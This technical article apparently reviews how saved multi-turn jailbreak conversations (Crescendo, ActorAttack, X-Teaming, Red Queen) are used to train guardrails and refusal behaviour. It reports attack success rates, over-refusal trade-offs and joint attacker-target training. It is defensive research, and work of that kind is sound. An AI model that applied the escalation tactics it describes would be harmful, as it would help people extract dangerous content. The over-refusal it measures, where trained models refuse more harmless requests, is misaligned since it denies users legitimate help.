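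However, the test had no harmless conversations, so it couldn't detect whether a list of suspicious techniques also makes the model flag more innocent role-play. Giarrusso and colleagues consider missed attacks worse than false alarms, but a chat product has far more innocent users than attackers.

Naming the technique was much harder than detecting an attack. In a second test, GPT-5 read both sides of the conversation up to the target's final response and had to name the techniques that would make the target comply. It found 22% of the human labels for the broadest categories without the list and 26% with it. Developers who want reliable tactic labels probably still need people to check them.

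Most tactic labels describe what the user does, so they should remain accurate more often than response labels when responses are regenerated. But if an attacker's tactic is to praise the last response and ask for more detail, the label may no longer make sense when the new response is a refusal.

### Long conversations that are harmless

A guardrail needs long harmless conversations in its training data, or it may learn to flag conversations just for being long. Kim avoided this by requiring at least eight user messages in both safe and unsafe conversations. The harmless conversations should also resemble attacks in other ways. For example, a novelist may ask for more and more detail about a crime, or a parent planning a treasure hunt may ask ten questions about hiding places.

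The choice of harmless conversations can change which method looks best. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tests a detector that extends GradSafe to conversations and reads only user turns. GradSafe measures how training on a prompt would change a language model's parameters and compares that change with a pattern typical of unsafe prompts. The extended detector scores groups of consecutive user messages and uses the highest score for the whole conversation.

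The detector had an ROC-AUC of 0.98 at separating human-written attacks from harmless conversations written by a model, meaning that a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation 98% of the time. When the harmless conversations were realistic, scoring one message at a time worked best. Longer groups of messages made the detector less accurate, apparently because the extra context made harmless conversations harder to tell from attacks. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* recommends setting thresholds on realistic conversations and adjusting them for length.

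Pham and colleagues deal with the problem by creating safe and unsafe conversations for each of ten patterns. For gradual escalation, 106 conversations are unsafe, and in the other 82 the assistant handles the escalation properly. A guardrail trained on both kinds can't succeed by flagging every conversation that becomes more specific. But the user often still has harmful intent in the safe conversations, so the training data also needs conversations with ordinary users.

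If a developer regenerates the responses in the attacks but keeps the original ones in the harmless conversations, a transcript guardrail could learn to separate the two groups by the new model's style, or by user questions that no longer follow from the responses. Such a guardrail would do well on test data made the same way but badly in real chats, where the same model responds in every conversation and users read its responses before replying.

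Regenerating the responses in both groups with the same model removes the difference in style. It also means that some questions in the harmless conversations no longer match the responses, because those users were replying to the original responses too. This takes more compute than reusing the harmless responses in HH-RLHF, and the guardrail still needs testing on live conversations in which the user's messages and the responses match.

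## Training the target model to refuse in long conversations

Developers can also use saved attacks to train the target model. A guardrail can learn from both harmful and harmless responses, but refusal training teaches the target to produce the last response in a conversation, with the earlier responses as context.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the target's parameters θ to reduce

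$$L(\theta) = -\log M_\theta(r^{*} \mid H_{t-1}, q_t)$$

where r* is the refusal or safe answer, q_t the user's latest message and H_{t-1} the conversation before it. The loss falls as the target becomes more likely to write r* at that point. The saved responses in H_{t-1} aren't there to be imitated, but they determine where the target practises refusing.

### Putting a refusal where the harm begins

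A successful attack ends with a response that nobody wants the target to learn. The usual solution has four steps:

1. A judge reads the conversation from the start and finds the first harmful response.
2. The developer removes that response and everything after it.
3. A person or a model writes a refusal or a safe answer to go in its place.
4. The developer fine-tunes the target on the result, usually along with ordinary conversations so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

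In the saved attack on the old museum bot, the bot mentions a cupboard, describes a locked box inside it, then confirms that the box contains the prize. A judge would probably choose the confirmation as the first harmful response, but a stricter judge might choose the description of the box. Training the bot to refuse earlier gives the attacker less information, but it may also make the bot refuse visitors who ask about the furniture out of curiosity.

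The developer has to delete the later messages because the attacker wrote them in reply to content that is no longer in the conversation. The example therefore ends at the first refusal and doesn't train the target to refuse again when the user rewords the request. To train that, the developer needs an attacker who can continue the conversation after the refusal.

### SafeMTData and XGuard-Train

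Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) used ActorAttack to build a safety dataset called SafeMTData, which they describe in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, the later version of their ActorAttack paper. They report that fine-tuning on it made models much more robust, with some loss of usefulness. Rahman and colleagues built a larger dataset, XGuard-Train, by running X-Teaming on 10,000 harmful requests and replacing the harmful responses with refusals. It has 30,000 conversations, which they describe as 20 times the size of SafeMTData, which would put SafeMTData at about 1,500. Conversations in both datasets average about five turns.

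Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData protected it well against some attacks. Rahman and colleagues report that ActorAttack's success rate fell from 79.0% to 21.4% and Crescendo's from 60.0% to 12.0%. But X-Teaming's success rate rose from 85.5% to 91.8%. X-Teaming had an advantage, because the researchers had chosen its settings by testing it on a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on SafeMTData.

They also fine-tuned two other models on general instruction data, alone or mixed with one of the safety datasets. They used 14,000 of the XGuard-Train conversations. The first two columns of figures in the table are attack success rates. XSTest measures whether a model refuses the right requests, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

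| Model and safety data | X-Teaming | ActorAttack | XSTest errors | GSM8K correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 80.5% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SafeMTData | 93.7% | 8.9% | 28.7% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XGuard-Train | 52.2% | 18.9% | 28.0% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 79.2% | 21.4% | 34.9% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% | 36.2% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% | 27.8% | 63% |

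On both models, each dataset protected better than the other against the attack that had produced it. XGuard-Train also helped against ActorAttack, though only slightly on Qwen. SafeMTData barely helped Qwen against X-Teaming.

The 93.7% and 52.2% come from a stronger version of X-Teaming with more plans and turns, so they aren't comparable with the 80.5% above them. In the text, Rahman and colleagues give 49.1% and 22.6% for the same two models, probably from the standard version. If so, SafeMTData did protect Llama against X-Teaming, though less than XGuard-Train did. The "28.3% improvement" in their introduction uses these lower figures and is the relative fall in the average success rate of the two attacks, from 29.0% to 20.8%.

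Training reduced Llama's ordinary ability only slightly, but training on SafeMTData more than halved Qwen's maths score. The effect on over-refusal is harder to judge, because the XSTest figure doesn't show how many of the errors were refusals of harmless requests. A model could also behave well on single questions and still refuse too often in long harmless conversations.

### Red Queen's pairs of answers

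Jiang and colleagues trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected answer to the same conversation. They took 20 successful attacks on Llama 3.1 70B for each combination of 40 scenarios and 14 categories of harm, giving 11,200 pairs. In each pair, the rejected answer was the 70B model's harmful response. They had Llama 3.1 405B write the preferred answer, with instructions to explain why the action was illegal and to relate the answer to the user's job or relationships.

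| Model | ASR before | ASR after | MMLU-Pro before and after | AlpacaEval before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 1.2% | 48.3, 48.3 | 27.8, 26.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.9% | 1.3% | 55.1, 55.1 | 34.9, 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50.2% | 0.1% | 64.5, 64.2 | 32.0, 32.1 |

The abstract reports a result below 1%, but this is true only of the largest model. Scores on MMLU-Pro (reasoning) and AlpacaEval (following instructions) changed little. Neither benchmark measures over-refusal, so the model might now refuse to answer a police officer's honest question about a threat.

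The test used 5,539 attacks that weren't in the training data but came from the same 40 scenarios, so the models may have learned to recognise the scenarios. The results also don't show how the models would do against Crescendo or a live attacker.

Mixing in other preference data weakened the defence. When Jiang and colleagues added about 11,500 pairs from HH-RLHF to the 70B model's training data, its ASR was 26.0% instead of 1.3%. They suspect that the two datasets conflict, since HH-RLHF reflects individual workers' intuitions about harm.

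More data doesn't necessarily give a better defence. The defence in *TRACE* (2026) uses 4,900 multi-turn conversations, less than half as many as Red Queen's, but it had the best score on *TRACE*'s own robustness measure against most of the attacks tested.

### Practising in another model's conversations

These datasets mostly train the target model on conversations it didn't help create. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen on the same XGuard-Train conversations, so at least one of them learned from conversations in which another model wrote the earlier responses. In Red Queen, the earlier assistant turns seem to be part of the prepared scenario.

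A target trained on another model's conversations may learn to refuse at the wrong moments. For example, a new museum bot trained on the old bot's conversations learns to decline after a reply about a cupboard. In a live conversation, it might instead tell the visitor about a clock with a secret drawer, and its training data contains no example of when to refuse after that reply.

Robotics researchers studied a similar problem in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why a program that copies well can still perform poorly. The program learns what to do in the situations the expert encounters, but a mistake can put it in a situation the expert never encountered, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

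If the program errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, the guarantee for a task of T steps is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\varepsilon$$

where J is the expected total cost, with at most 1 per step, π* is the expert and π̂ the program. The square arises because an early mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. With an error rate of 1%, the extra cost could be as high as 1 over ten steps and 4 over 20. The bound describes the worst case, but some tasks do behave this badly.

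Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), lets the program act and asks the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. The program then trains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats. After enough rounds, the guarantee for the best version becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here ε_N is the lowest average error a single policy could achieve over the situations from all N rounds, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over, and O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with the task length T. If u is small, the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T².

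In one experiment, a program learned to steer in a kart-racing game from a person's driving. Training on more of the person's laps didn't stop the program from falling off the track, because the laps were too alike to show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, it stopped falling off.

Another experiment, on reading handwritten words, involves a task closer to a chatbot's because each predicted letter becomes part of the input for the next. A program that always received the correct previous letter during training identified 83.6% of letters, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The gain is modest, perhaps because the previous letter was only a small part of the input, whereas the target's own responses can make up most of the text in a long conversation.

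### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

The argument carries over well to an attacker that follows a fixed rule. With a script, the developer can send the saved messages to the current target, have a careful model or person write the right response wherever the target goes wrong, add these examples to the data and retrain. The developer has to run a response-dependent attack again in each round. An attacking program that reacts to the target still resembles the race track if its method never changes.

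An attacker who keeps failing will try something else, unlike a race track, which stays the same as the driver improves. The guarantee also covers only average performance, while an attacker looks for the rare failures. If a target gives in during 1% of conversations and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

Mistakes are also harder to undo than in the game, which puts a fallen kart back on the track. A target can't take back instructions that the attacker has already read, so u is large for a fully harmful response. A small concession is more like drifting towards the edge of the track, and practice at stopping after one could help.

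These results don't show how much refusal training weakens when the responses come from another model. Red Queen provides some evidence. Its 70B model was trained against harmful answers it had written itself, its 405B model was trained on safe answers it had written itself, and its 8B model had written neither set. All three ended with an ASR of about 1% or lower, so training on another model's final answers still worked on familiar scenarios. But the models also differ in size, and the earlier assistant turns were the same for all three.

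To test directly whether it matters whose earlier responses the training conversations contain, one could train two copies of a model on the same scripted user messages, one with another model's responses and the other with its own, and then have the same live attacker try to jailbreak both. Scripts would make the comparison fairer than Crescendo transcripts would, because Crescendo's messages were written in reply to the original model's responses. The refusal would have to be placed carefully in each conversation, because the two sets of responses might first become harmful at different turns.

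### Training against an attacker that changes

In joint training, an attacking model and the target improve in turn. The attacks are then aimed at the current target, and the target learns from its own responses. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B in this way, switching between the two models every ten steps. Half of the target's training requests were harmful and half harmless. It responded several times to each, and training made the better-scoring responses more likely. The scores were

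$$R_{\text{harmful}} = 1-\frac{a(c+d)}{200} \qquad R_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{a\,d}{100}$$

where a judge rates from 0 to 10 how well the response matches the request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). Refusing a harmless request earns little or nothing, which discourages the target from refusing everything. For a harmful request, a refusal can earn the full score of 1, while a harmless but detailed response that the judge considers fully on topic earns 0.5. The target may therefore learn to refuse where a careful safe answer would be more useful.

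The next table compares the result with two earlier methods of joint training, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. WildJailbreak and DAN are collections of jailbreak prompts. The last two columns show how often the model answered harmless requests that were designed to look harmful.

| Training of Qwen 2.5 7B | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, DAN | Answered, WildJailbreak | Answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
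| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

Training against a stronger attacker made the target safer, but the target also refused more harmless requests. It refused 11.2% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, up from 0.8% before training, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe its compliance as still high. General knowledge scores hardly changed. AdvGame protected better against both collections of jailbreak prompts but refused far more of XSTest's harmless questions.

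The attacker also has to be good from the start. When both models began untrained, the target quickly outpaced the attacker, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Starting with an untrained attacker raised the ASR on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, averaged over three runs, though results varied widely.

All of these targets were trained on single prompts, so the figures aren't evidence about long conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method can also run over several turns, with the target's own responses in the history, and they suggest that longer interactions could make targets more robust. *MTSA* (2025) had already proposed several rounds of red-teaming to train models for multi-turn safety. *MAGIC* (2026), another joint training method, reports that its benefits carried over to X-Teaming's multi-turn attacks.

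Training against a live attacker doesn't guarantee that the target model sees varied attacks. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, the attacker eventually presented almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. They think this may explain why the target still complied with about a quarter of the DAN prompts. They also stopped training once the attacker's score levelled off, because the target might otherwise have overfit to a few tricks.

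*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tracks this narrowing over three training runs. Its target, Phi-4-mini, is trained on each round's successful attacks only if there are at least four usable pairs of answers. A target that improves may therefore be trained in fewer rounds, even if a different kind of attack would still work on it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding jailbreaks in varied styles from outside sources to the target model's training. Saved transcripts could supply some of that variety, even though the responses in them came from other models.
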